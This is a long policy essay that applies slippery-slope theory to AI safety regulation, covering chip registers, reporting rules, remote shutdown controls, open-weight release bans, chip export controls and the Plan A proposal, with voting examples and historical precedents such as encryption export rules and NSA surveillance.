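Economists have come closer to testing the whole mechanism by studying the value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production. Its supporters say it raises money with unusually little waste. American opponents fear it for the same reason, calling it a "money machine" that they expect to produce a larger government. Here A is the tax and B is the growth of government.

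*Is the VAT a Money Machine?* (Keen and Lockwood, 2006) examined members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, all of which except the United States had adopted a VAT. Total taxes in the adopting countries rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points of GDP between the year before adoption and 2003. The rise alone doesn't show that the VAT led to higher taxes, since voters who wanted a larger government might have chosen both.

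Keen and Lockwood modelled a government with two taxes to separate the two explanations. If voters want more public spending, the government raises more from both taxes. If one tax becomes more efficient, the government raises more in total but uses part of the gain to cut the other tax. A fall in other taxes therefore suggests that the VAT itself made a difference. Countries vary widely. New Zealand's VAT brought in about 9% of GDP while its total taxes rose by only 4.5 points, but Denmark's total rose by 17.7 points, far more than its VAT raised.

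Keen and Lockwood concluded that, after allowing for other differences, countries with a VAT raise more revenue, and that the tax's efficiency explains this better than a preference for larger government does. They added that the effect "may not be large". Marginal Revolution's *Is the VAT a money machine?* (2010) quotes their further caveat that "in a purely statistical sense" there is no strong evidence that the VAT caused government to grow.

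Later work has not settled the matter. Lockwood and Keen (2007), in *The Value-Added Tax*, studied a larger set of countries and found that adopting a VAT could raise or lower revenue, although most adopters seemed to have gained a more effective tax. Alavuotunki, Haapanen and Pirttilä, to whom Keen and Lockwood gave their data and code, found that the VAT had not raised revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *Is the VAT a money machine?* (2024) mentions evidence of reverse causation, in which demand for public spending leads countries to adopt the tax.

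By 2006 about 130 countries had adopted a VAT, and economists with decades of data still disagree about whether it made governments larger. So we can't be very confident that a register would lead to permits just because it would make them cheaper. The tax evidence also suggests that governments may use a more efficient tool partly to replace worse ones. For example, a government with a good register might relax broad restrictions on chip sales because it could see which buyers mattered.

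The comparison is less reassuring about secret misuse. Keen and Lockwood found that citizens are likely to lose from a money machine only under quite extreme assumptions about politicians' preferences or about how poorly elections restrain them. Voters notice when a tax goes up, but they may never learn that an official has searched a register for his critics.

### What each AI safety power would make cheaper

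Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe ways to govern AI through its hardware, including an international chip registry, compulsory reporting of training runs and remote enforcement through the chips. They don't endorse all of these, and they warn about the concentration of power and threats to privacy.

A chip register would save officials the work of finding owners, but the largest owners are easy to find without one. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale training is easy to detect, partly because the data centres use so much power. A government could impose permits on those sites without ever having had a register. A register would save much more work in finding a university cluster or a start-up's machines in a rented building, but the safety case for controlling those is weaker. So the analogy with guns,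 which are easy to hide, fits small owners better than large ones.

Reports of training runs would show officials what developers are doing with their chips. An official who knew about a run and had the developer's own test results could more easily interfere before a release, by applying pressure when a delay would hurt most. If cloud companies had to report too, officials could also identify a customer and press the company to cut off his access. How much easier interference would become depends on who has to report. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government could identify so few companies without the rule, though it would learn more about their models and security from the reports.

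Remote controls in chips would probably lower costs the most. Without them, a government that wants to stop someone from computing has to cut off the power, seize the machines or get the owner to obey an order. With them, it can send a command, and sending it to a thousand owners takes little more work than sending it to one. As with GPS, the saving comes from needing fewer people. Remote controls are also harder to add later than a register is. A frightened legislature could have a list of large clusters drawn up within weeks, but it could not easily add a switch to chips that people already own. Installing the switch in advance might therefore make a mass shutdown possible as well as cheaper.

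A government that already employs people to test AI models would find licensing easier to introduce, since a licensing office needs people who can examine a model and they take years to recruit. Having these testers would make it only slightly easier to check models for politically unwelcome answers, because that takes far less skill than checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a ministry could hire people to do it at any time. Staff can also object, leak or resign, a safeguard that a switch in a chip does not provide.

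### Building capacity on purpose

Winter and Bullock want governments to deliberately make later regulation easier. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if necessary. They think there is a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what dangers it would bring, and the institutions to deal with them would take years to build. They therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless.

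The proposals are mostly about information and people. Developers would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government, and auditors would later check their claims. The law would protect employees who warned officials about serious dangers, even when nobody had broken a law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, a permanent legal basis and more money. The government would also write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft and make it easier to hire experts, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies.

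All of this would help a sensible regulator, but some of it would also help a vindictive one. Winter and Bullock discuss this objection under the heading "Giving the Government a Hammer". They call it legitimate and admit that they cannot promise there will be no abuse, but reply that their proposals are not weighty powers that lend themselves to it. That reply misses how the cost-lowering slope works. Registering a gun is not a weighty burden either, but a register would make it easier to confiscate guns later. Winter and Bullock also argue against writing detailed rules early, partly because regulatory regimes are hard to undo, and a reporting system may be hard to undo too.

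They also rely on oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. This would help against an overzealous agency but not against a White House that wanted to misuse it. Their own example, the dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, shows the difficulty. They write that the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They also say that in a real emergency, one might want the executive to be able to take exactly those actions.

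They are more persuasive when they distinguish between kinds of capacity. They chose not to recommend a major expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, because of the risk of abuse. They argue that many other measures would help a government protect citizens more than they would help it threaten them. This is plausible for testing staff and whistleblower protections, but less so for detailed reports on unreleased models, which would help anyone who wanted to pressure a developer.

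Winter and Bullock disagree more sharply with the engineer about definitions. She wanted a threshold that only the legislature could change, but they would usually let an agency decide what counts as a frontier model. They point to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. A fixed threshold can go out of date, but an agency that can lower the threshold by itself can extend the register to smaller owners with almost no effort. As a compromise, the agency could lower the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after a year unless the legislature approved it.

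Capacity could also make regulation milder. Winter and Bullock warn that unprepared governments may regulate harshly or incompetently once they realise what is at stake. Banning all large training runs takes little expertise, but identifying the one dangerous model and holding it back takes a lot. Skilled staff therefore make the narrow response easier without making the ban much easier. This should be more reassuring to someone who fears panic than to someone who fears malice, because the ability to act narrowly would also help an official who wants to hurt one particular company.

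### When the cost does not fall

A government can sometimes design a first power so that it does not make the next one easier to add. In Volokh's camera example, it could buy cameras that do not work with face-recognition software. It could likewise keep a register of how many chips each region has but not who owns them. The register would show how much training capacity existed without helping an official find a critic's computers. This works only if the agency never collects the owners' names, because a new order would be enough to undo a promise not to look at them.

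A register without names, however, could not help inspectors find whoever was running a dangerous training run. Sastry and colleagues suggest more research on privacy-preserving technology, including ways to monitor what chips are doing without exposing everything about the work. They would also exclude small-scale computing altogether. This would reduce safety only slightly, and the owners whom officials would otherwise find hardest to trace would stay off the list.

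A register of AI chips would also go out of date faster than a register of guns. A gun lasts for decades, so Volokh thinks a registration from years ago might still justify a search, but owners replace AI chips much sooner. If the law required the agency to delete old entries and the legislature to renew the register every few years, a later government that wanted to require permits might have to pay to rebuild much of the list.

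Using a power may also stay difficult when a second party has to consent. Sastry and colleagues include control by several parties among the ways to prevent risky training runs. A legislature could apply the same principle to remote shutdowns by requiring that chips obey a command only if both a minister and a judge have approved it. The minister would then have to persuade the judge each time, however easy the command was to send. If the second approver were instead an official the minister could dismiss, the requirement would make shutdowns very little harder.

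## How limits on sharing AI models create a need for more enforcement

If a first power fails, that can also make a harsher one more likely. When many people ignore a government ban, some who never wanted the ban may support tough enforcement because they dislike seeing a law broken more than they dislike the ban itself. Volokh calls this an enforcement-need slippery slope. Limits on publishing model weights seem more prone to it than other AI safety powers, because anyone can copy a file once it is on the internet.

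### A vote on open-weight models

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* explains the mechanism with a hypothetical vote on marijuana, and the same numbers can be applied to open-weight models. Suppose voters have three options. Option 0 lets anyone publish any model. Option A bans publishing the weights of the most capable models, but provides for few inspectors and small fines. Option B combines the same ban with monitoring of the sites that host models, the people who download them and the chips that run them. Any change to the status quo needs 55% of the vote.

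| Group | Order of preference | Outlook | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, A, B | Restrict publication as little as possible | 10% |
| 2 | 0, B, A | A ban is a mistake, but a ban that people ignore is worse | 20% |
| 3 | A, 0, B | A light ban is good, but monitoring is very bad | 20% |
| 4 | A, B, 0 | A light ban is best, and free release is very bad | 10% |
| 5 | B, 0, A | A strict ban is best, and an ignored one is worst | 10% |
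| 6 | B, A, 0 | Do as much as possible to stop dangerous releases | 30% |

Each group votes for a change if it prefers the new position to the current one.

| Proposed change | Groups in favour | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to B | 4, 5, 6 | 50% | Fails |
| 0 to A | 3, 4, 6 | 60% | Passes |
| A to B | 2, 5, 6 | 60% | Passes |
| B to 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 50% | Fails |

The voters would have rejected B outright, but they reach it in two steps without anyone changing their mind. If the engineer sees a release ban the way she sees the chip register, she belongs in group 3. She then votes for the light ban, gets the monitoring she likes least, and cannot return to free release. She cannot return to the light ban either, because only groups 1, 3 and 4, which make up 40%, would vote for it.

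The slide depends on group 2. Suppose some of its members move to group 1, which would rather put up with evasion than with monitoring. The first step still passes and the return to 0 still fails, because both groups vote the same way on those questions. But if *g* is the share of voters left in group 2, support for going from A to B is

$$g + 10\% + 30\%,$$

which reaches 55% only if *g* is at least 15%. Below that, the country adopts the light ban and keeps it.

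People in group 4 prefer monitoring to free release but stop supporting monitoring once a light ban (A) exists. Passing A therefore changes support for B by the size of group 2 minus the size of group 4, which here is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. If the two groups were the same size, passing A would not change support for B.

The Volokh Conspiracy also gives a version in which the slide still happens even though group 2 is only 2% of voters. There, 54% already prefer B to free release, so B is only one point short of passing anyway. Refusing A would protect the engineer only until another 1% of voters changed sides.

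### Who would switch sides

William Howard Taft belonged to Group 2. He opposed Prohibition before it began because he thought a national ban on alcohol would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Later, as a judge, he upheld harsh measures to enforce it, including warrantless wiretaps.

A release ban could also create a group 2 for commercial reasons. An American company that publishes its models would probably prefer no ban. But if the law stopped it from publishing while Chinese rivals kept publishing, the company might prefer a ban on everyone to a ban on itself alone. It could lobby for repeal instead, but in the example only 40% of voters would support that.

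People may also become less sympathetic to those who break the law. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a marijuana ban drives out law-abiding dealers and leaves the criminal ones, so voters come to think the typical dealer deserves harsh treatment. A ban on releasing AI models would probably have the same effect. Universities and established companies would stop publishing powerful models, and most of those who continued would be anonymous or abroad.

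In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the government to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. He sees driving these models underground as a benefit, arguing that ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as other things sold on the dark web. He may well be right about ordinary companies, but driving the models underground would also make it politically easier to monitor everyone who still downloaded them.

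Politicians have their own reasons to escalate, because voters tend to admire persistence and see retreat as failure. A minister whose ban isn't working will find it easier to ask for more inspectors than to admit that the ban was a mistake. Volokh suggests pairing the first step with an assurance that the feared later step will not follow. For a release ban, legislators could write into the statute that it gives no power over people who download or run a model. A later legislature could remove that clause, but it would have to do so openly.

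### From copied files to hosting sites

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. Licence terms do not help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

A ban on releasing AI models has to prevent nearly every violation, because once someone publishes a model, everyone can get it. A marijuana ban can work despite a good deal of evasion, since each sale supplies only one buyer. If only a few companies can train a dangerous model, inspectors can enforce a release ban without watching users by checking those companies before they publish anything, and there may be very little evasion to punish.

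This works only for companies within the government's reach. Under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, examined the options for open weights. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that if other capable countries do not impose similar restrictions, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

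By 2026, many of the leading open-weight models came from China. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. One Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen, was the basis for about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. An American ban on releasing open-weight models would therefore have left many of the leading ones available from the start, even if every American company had obeyed it.

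The gap became a political issue on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, meaning that it was trained on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that sanctions and export restrictions were possible. Stout (2026) observes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the alleged offences were fraudulent access to Fable and the use of smuggled chips, neither of which involved publishing weights.

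Some officials went further and suggested restricting Chinese open models themselves. The chip maker Nvidia and a new lobby group for small technology companies campaigned against the idea. MacCarthy thinks their campaign worked too well, because the government's new voluntary safety review apparently exempts all open-weight models, including American ones. In August 2026, the United States was therefore still close to position 0.

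MacCarthy wants to ban open-weight models that fail their assessments, though he calls a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea. He thinks the narrower ban could be enforced, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach facilities abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to address this.

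His proposal includes the part of B that covers hosting sites, but not the part that covers individual users. That is a sensible place to stop, because a few large companies are much easier to supervise than millions of people. Users would still share copies directly with each other, though, and a later government could cite this as a reason to monitor them.

Existing American law would make even the hosting stage difficult. Stout explains that adding a company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, does not stop an American from downloading its published model. Export rules generally do not cover freely published software. The president's emergency economic powers do not extend to informational materials, an exemption courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A ban on hosting would probably need a new statute, and some commenters to NTIA argued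 that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. The voting example leaves out such legal barriers, which might defeat B in court even if it had a 60% majority.

China may close the gap itself by restricting exports of its own models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The thresholds for models include training runs of 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access through websites and apps. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

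ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright prohibitions and 26 licence requirements in the draft rules. It adds that the meaning of "exporting" a model is unclear, since a model is not a physical item. If the final rules treat publication as export, Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models, and an American release ban would then face far less evasion. How much enforcement a ban needs can therefore depend more on what another government does than on the ban's own terms.

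### How chip controls widened

Export controls on chips provide better evidence, because they have been in force for longer and buyers have repeatedly found ways around them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered advanced chips worldwide and the weights of certain closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports Nvidia's complaint that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

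According to Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*, critics say this decision allowed Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would require a licence for any buyer headquartered in China, wherever it operated.

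Chinese companies could still rent chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes one supplier, the Singapore-based Megaspeed, which provided them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the US government also restricted renting. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that chip suppliers now need permission to sell to data centres that let Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of about 330 advanced chips. Data centres and exporters must also investigate who owns their customers.

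A rule about selling chips thus became a rule about renting them, with added checks on customers. The engineer could fairly cite this as a case in which evasion led to wider controls, but it does not show that a group 2 was involved. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". People like him had wanted strict controls all along, so they belong in group 6, and evasion gave them an occasion to act without changing their minds. The companies that lost access were also foreign and had no vote, whereas American start-ups facing the same checks would resist much harder.

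An administration can tighten or abandon an export rule without asking Congress, and in May 2025 it abandoned one. This differs from the voting example, in which no one can get from B back to 0.

Chip rules have begun to cover model weights. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says that American rules from January 2026 require chip makers to certify that their customers promise not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without first telling the US government. The rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Alexander, who follows chip policy a little, does not remember hearing about them at the time.

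### Whether falling costs force the rules to spread

The economist Robin Hanson argued in September 2026 that AI regulation would have to spread even if nobody evaded it. Supporters of regulation want to control a few frontier companies, because only those companies can build models that might escape human control. But Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. As costs fall, more companies and countries can afford a model of any given ability, so a regulator that wants to keep controlling models of that ability must supervise more and more people, and eventually ordinary chips as well as specialised ones.

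Suppose the law covers every model as capable as one that costs $100 million today. If the cost falls tenfold a year, such a model will cost $100,000 in three years, and the law will cover thousands of small firms even though legislators never voted to include them.

However, Hanson's figure describes the cost of using a model, and a release ban applies to people who train one. Those costs can fall at very different speeds. Alexander says that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, while the price of running a model falls by about 98%. If cheaper chips were the only source of savings, the $100 million model would take about 19 years to reach $100,000:

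$$0.7^{19.4} \approx 0.001.$$

Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so the true figure is probably between three and 19 years. Where it falls in that range matters a great deal, because a government with 15 years can anticipate the problem, build defences and reconsider the law several times.

The fall in running costs also lets more people use a dangerous model after someone has published it. When running a model costs almost nothing, controlling its users is close to hopeless, so it becomes more important to stop the first release.

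A legislature could avoid some of the widening in the law's scope by regulating only the most capable models at any given time. The law would then stop covering models of a given ability as better ones appeared. China's draft contains both fixed and relative thresholds. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover more developers as more of them became able to afford that much computation, while a threshold limited to the top ten models would never cover more than ten.

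Hanson thinks this option might make sense if the only danger is that the most powerful systems escape control, since still more powerful systems under human control could restrain the weaker ones. He adds that it would fail if the law held the best models back, because other developers would catch up with them and come under the law too. It is also unsuitable for some other dangers, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after 50 others overtake it.

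Hanson also claims that no clear line separates AI from other software, so a regulator could end up covering most computing. A numerical threshold would help here, as it does with the chip register. He adds that many agencies have slowly expanded their scope even when technology and public opinion had not changed. He gives no count of the agencies that did so or of those that did not, so this claim adds little to the engineer's case.

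### Plan A and the home computer

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, published a proposal that illustrates Hanson's argument. The proposal is called Plan A (unrelated to the first step A). *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year story to 2040 in which America makes only good choices. The plan centres on a deal between the United States and China to pause improvements in AI software from about 2030. Each side would need to know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could cheat.

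Several critics called this a global panopticon. Alexander replied that it amounts to inspections and paperwork for a small number of companies. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and admit inspectors. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information about their work and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

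Alexander guesses that all this would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He compares it with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories, pharmacies and doctors but have not created a police state. He estimates that the chip industry is now more heavily regulated than 40% of American industries and would become more heavily regulated than 75% of them. A chip expert he consulted estimated that the figure would rise from 20% to 95%.

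He also accepts that enforcement can do more harm than the rule it serves, and mentions the police raids and drug cartels that followed the ban on cocaine. But he argues that chip rules would be easy to enforce, because a few big companies make the chips and other big companies buy them. This is the right kind of reply to an enforcement-need argument, because if hardly anyone can evade A, nobody will need B to catch them.

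The reply depends on ordinary computers staying nearly useless for training frontier models, as they are now. An Nvidia H100, one of the main AI chips, costs about $40,000, and linking hundreds of weaker chips to replace it wastes most of their computing power. The largest training run spread across different sites was about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that someone would need 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model.

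The plan does not assume that this will last. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s. He stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop and that buyers would just pay more until the redesigned chips arrived.

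So Hanson is right that the rules would spread to consumer hardware under this plan and condition. Alexander is also right that they would still apply to manufacturers, and that no inspector would have to visit anyone's home. But he doesn't address how much a redesigned chip would restrict its owner. Graphics and AI training both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that does one well and the other badly may be hard to build. A chip that detected and blocked training would enforce the government's definition of training in people's homes, and a later government could change that definition.

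Training methods could also improve so much that the 5–10% estimate no longer holds. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs that greatly reduce the compute needed have been rare. That is more reassuring about a single leap than about many small improvements over a decade.

The same plan could need stricter enforcement even if consumer hardware did not change. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal would pause software while compute kept growing, to about 100 times its starting level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought worries that a collapse of the deal would then be far more dangerous. Inspectors would also have to be more thorough as compute grew. If they missed 1% of all compute in 2033, the hidden share would be about as large as the whole world's stock when the pause began.

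Inspecting only a few companies could still allow mass surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on a discussion forum, argues that the plan would make governments physically able to read almost everything that passes through AI systems. The plan does provide for some services that keep no record of users' conversations. By the critique's account, however, it would guarantee this protection only for computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips, and would allow up to 100 billion, a million times as much, without it. If most people came to rely on AI for their work and private lives, an official with access to a few data centres would have access to information about all of them.

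People can run open-weight models on their own machines, where officials can't monitor them. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander says that nobody would search computers for old models, and that the ban would work because Chinese companies would stop making new ones. But anyone who wanted an up-to-date model would have to use a monitored one. In place of open weights, the plan would require companies to publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the duty to publish.

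Replying to the critique, a member of the group behind Plan A wrote that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with far more private use. In the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, another member called the greater role for government a real downside for anyone who expects governments to use it badly. The first concession matters more, because if the plan can do without the open-weights ban, the ban's supporters need a better reason for it than the deal with China, and the engineer could support the inspections while opposing the ban.

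### When evasion ended in relaxation

Evasion does not always lead to harsher enforcement. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to guess. To avoid the licence, American companies sold foreigners versions with short keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption in the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

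Meanwhile, strong encryption software spread abroad despite the export rules. In 1991, an American programmer named Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. The government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a working program.

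Officials did try to move towards something like B. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a copy of every key, and hardly anyone bought it. In 1997 the FBI asked Congress to require similar access to encryption sold inside the United States. One House committee approved such a requirement, but it never became law. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export controls, so companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world after a single review.

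The voting example helps explain why this slide stopped. Group 2 seems to have been small. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, so businesses that disliked the export controls did not want them enforced more strictly. The people who broke or challenged the rules were programmers and professors, not criminals. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, persuaded a federal court that computer code is a form of speech. NTIA reports a suggestion that AI companies could use the reasoning in his case to challenge export restrictions on model weights. The president could also relax the controls without a 55% majority for repeal.

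Open-weight models have some of the same protection, since start-ups and universities depend on them and the campaign of July 2026 showed that their defenders can win. But two differences should worry the engineer. First, training a model requires scarce chips, which the government could control if its release ban were failing, whereas any competent programmer could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer. Second, the government has already learned how to trace those chips for its dispute with China.

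The other difference is what a failure would look like. The public never saw a disaster it could blame on exported encryption, which made it easy for politicians to drop the controls. If terrorists used a leaked model to make a pathogen, many members of group 1 would probably move to group 2 within days, and some would go straight to group 6.

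## How new monitoring powers become normal

In the vote on open-weight models, people changed sides without changing their opinions, but living with a power can also change opinions. Volokh calls this an attitude-altering slippery slope, in which the existence of A makes B look more normal or better justified, so more people support B.

Some supporters of B have counted on this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* recounts that the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns, called a ban on assault weapons purely symbolic. He valued it because it would "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons" before their eventual confiscation. If a minister defended the chip register this way, the engineer would be right to worry. But she would learn only what he wanted, and he might be wrong about how the public would react.

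### Taking the law as a guide to what is right

Most people have no time to study chip policy, so they may rely on existing law to judge what is dangerous. Volokh gives the example of someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote, but reasons that Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, so it is probably dangerous. He calls this the is-ought heuristic, because people infer what ought to be from what is. The heuristic is often sensible, but a voter who uses it might conclude from the existence of a chip register that large clusters are dangerous, and then find it reasonable to require permits for them.

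In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress considered a similar power to track the email addresses people wrote to and the web pages they visited. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, both sides mostly argued about how closely this resembled recording phone numbers, and few asked whether the 1979 decision had been right. This is one observer's impression, and it doesn't show that the decision turned any opponents of internet tracking into supporters.

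People also have to guess the principle behind a law. Red-light cameras might rest on the idea that the government may photograph people who are breaking traffic laws, or on the much broader idea that it may record anything people do in public, which would justify cameras on every street. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that people forget the original debate while the law remains. They forget qualifications too. Justice Holmes wrote that free speech does not protect "falsely shouting fire in a theater", but when Volokh searched news stories published before 2002, he got 333 results for the phrase and only 72 when he included "falsely". Writing a narrow reason into an AI statute is a good answer to the logical slope, but it helps less here because few voters will remember it.

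If the is-ought heuristic is at work, people who learn that A is law should become more favourable to B than similar people who haven't learned this, and the change should be greatest among those without settled views. A rise in support for B after A passes isn't enough to show this, because the scare that produced A may also have raised support for B. Researchers could run a better test by telling a random half of a sample that a chip register already exists, then asking everyone whether they support permits.

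Pollsters came close to this in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Pew Research Center's *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns* (2016) reports that 25% of people favoured the surveillance when the question didn't mention courts, and 37% did when it mentioned court approval. The 12-point difference fits the heuristic, but a court is also a safeguard, and some people may simply have liked having a judge oversee the NSA. The question also measured support for the approved programme, not for further surveillance.

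Volokh suggests that this kind of slope is more likely when people have no strong views, judge cases pragmatically, trust the legal system and find the subject complicated. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven.

### Learning the right or the wrong lesson

People may also come to support B because A seems to have worked, as with the small school-voucher scheme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* accepts that this may be a good way to learn. The engineer could welcome other people's change of mind if she doubted her own view of permits and expected that whatever persuaded them would persuade her too, but if she is sure permits are wrong, she will see it as a danger.

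They may also learn the wrong lesson. If crime falls after a new gun law, people may credit the law even if the real cause was a change in the age of the population. AI safety powers invite this mistake because the disasters they exist to prevent are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI disaster is 2% a year if a register does nothing and 1% a year if it works. The chance of ten quiet years is then

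$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.817 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.99^{10}\approx 0.904.$$

After those ten years, a legislator who initially thought the register was equally likely to work or do nothing should be only about 53% confident that it works. A minister who had staked his career on it would probably claim to be much more confident.

Volokh advises opponents of B to insist on a sound method for evaluating A while A is still under debate, because they have more bargaining power then. For a chip register, evaluators could count the dangerous training runs it helped inspectors find.

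### How the middle option moves

In one experiment that Volokh describes, people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, and half preferred the mid-range model. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, people favoured the mid-range model over the cheap one by more than 2.5 to 1. Adding the expensive camera should not have changed people's preference between the other two. Other researchers have found the same effect in mock juries.

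Before a country has a chip register, its options might be no register, a register or permits, so permits look extreme. Once it has a register, the options might be the register, permits or government ownership of every large cluster, so permits look like a compromise. If the slope works this way, more people should prefer permits to a register when government ownership is also an option, and the option of having no register must have dropped out of the debate.

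Congress has reduced surveillance powers after expanding them. The Patriot Act of October 2001 widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism. After Snowden's disclosures, many people wanted to end the NSA's mass collection of data, and in June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism* explains that under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the government needed a warrant to get them. This was a compromise, but it left the government with less power than before. A preference for compromise leads to stronger powers only while nobody is seriously proposing to reduce them.

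### Small changes that nobody fights

A government can also reach B through a series of changes that each seem too small to fight. Volokh calls this small-change tolerance. The engineer's colleagues might march against permits for every cluster but ignore an agency that lowers the register's threshold from 10,000 chips to 9,000 and then to 8,000. Journalists would rather cover the first step than the sixth. Voters who don't much care tend to defer to officials and experts. Someone who objects to a tiny change can look like an extremist, so moderate people keep quiet. A committed minority can therefore get many small changes passed even when the majority mildly disagrees.

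If this is happening, we would expect most people to be unaware of the individual changes and to object more strongly when they see the whole sequence at once. It can happen even if their opinion of B has not improved.

Snowden's disclosures are a poor test of whether people overlook surveillance that grows in small steps. Officials had kept the programme secret, so the public could not have noticed it growing even in large steps. People learned about years of surveillance in one summer, and approval of the collection fell from 48% in June 2013 to 40% in January 2014, according to Pew Research Center.

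Legislators can make small changes easier to notice by giving a power an expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress has had to renew it repeatedly since 2008. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) notes that members of both parties pushed for stronger privacy protections at each renewal.

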